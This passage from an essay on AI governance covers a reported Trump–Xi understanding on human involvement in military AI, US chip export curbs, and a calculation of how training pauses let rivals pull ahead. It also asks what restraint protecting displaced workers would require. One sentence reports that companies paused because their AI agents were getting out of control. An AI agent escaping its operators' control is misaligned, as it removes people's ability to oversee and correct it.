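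Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, went somewhat further when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. An army that kept this promise could make a real sacrifice by giving up some speed, although an officer who approved every machine recommendation within a second would arguably satisfy it too. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

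Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days before he spoke, his government had tightened its chip restrictions. The new rules also limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

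The chip restrictions show that a government can slow AI development. They have reportedly delayed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But they are difficult to enforce. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips. Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips, which may weaken America's control over them. Because the restrictions apply to a rival, they are a way of competing. The same control over chips could help enforce a mutual limit, but only if the United States also accepted that limit.

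### Short pauses and lasting selection

The pauses of 2026 showed that AI companies can stop, but they were too short to test whether restrained companies survive. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the length of tasks the models can complete doubles every four months, roughly the pace since 2024. If one company stops improving its models for 11 days, its rival's models will be able to handle tasks about 6% longer, a difference customers may not notice. After a six-month pause, the rival's models could handle tasks almost three times as long, and after a year, eight times as long.

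Regular short pauses could also add up. If a company stopped for 25 days every year, about the combined length of OpenAI's two training pauses, a rival that never stopped would be about 15% ahead after one year and roughly four times ahead after ten. If the law made every company stop for the same 25 days, none would fall behind the others.

The companies paused to make their agents safer, because the agents were getting out of control. But a more reliable agent is also easier to employ. If an insurance company has kept its clerks because it does not trust AI with customers' records, better security may persuade it to replace them. A successful safety pause could therefore speed up the loss of work that premise 2 predicts.

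Protecting people who are no longer useful would require greater restraint. A company might have to give up a safe, profitable system because it would take land or income that people live on, or a government might have to keep supporting its citizens while a rival spent the money on machines. The companies' pauses, the White House accord and the talks with China did not require this. Public pensions come closer, and Lindert found that countries' social spending had almost no net economic cost, but those countries still needed most of their people to work.
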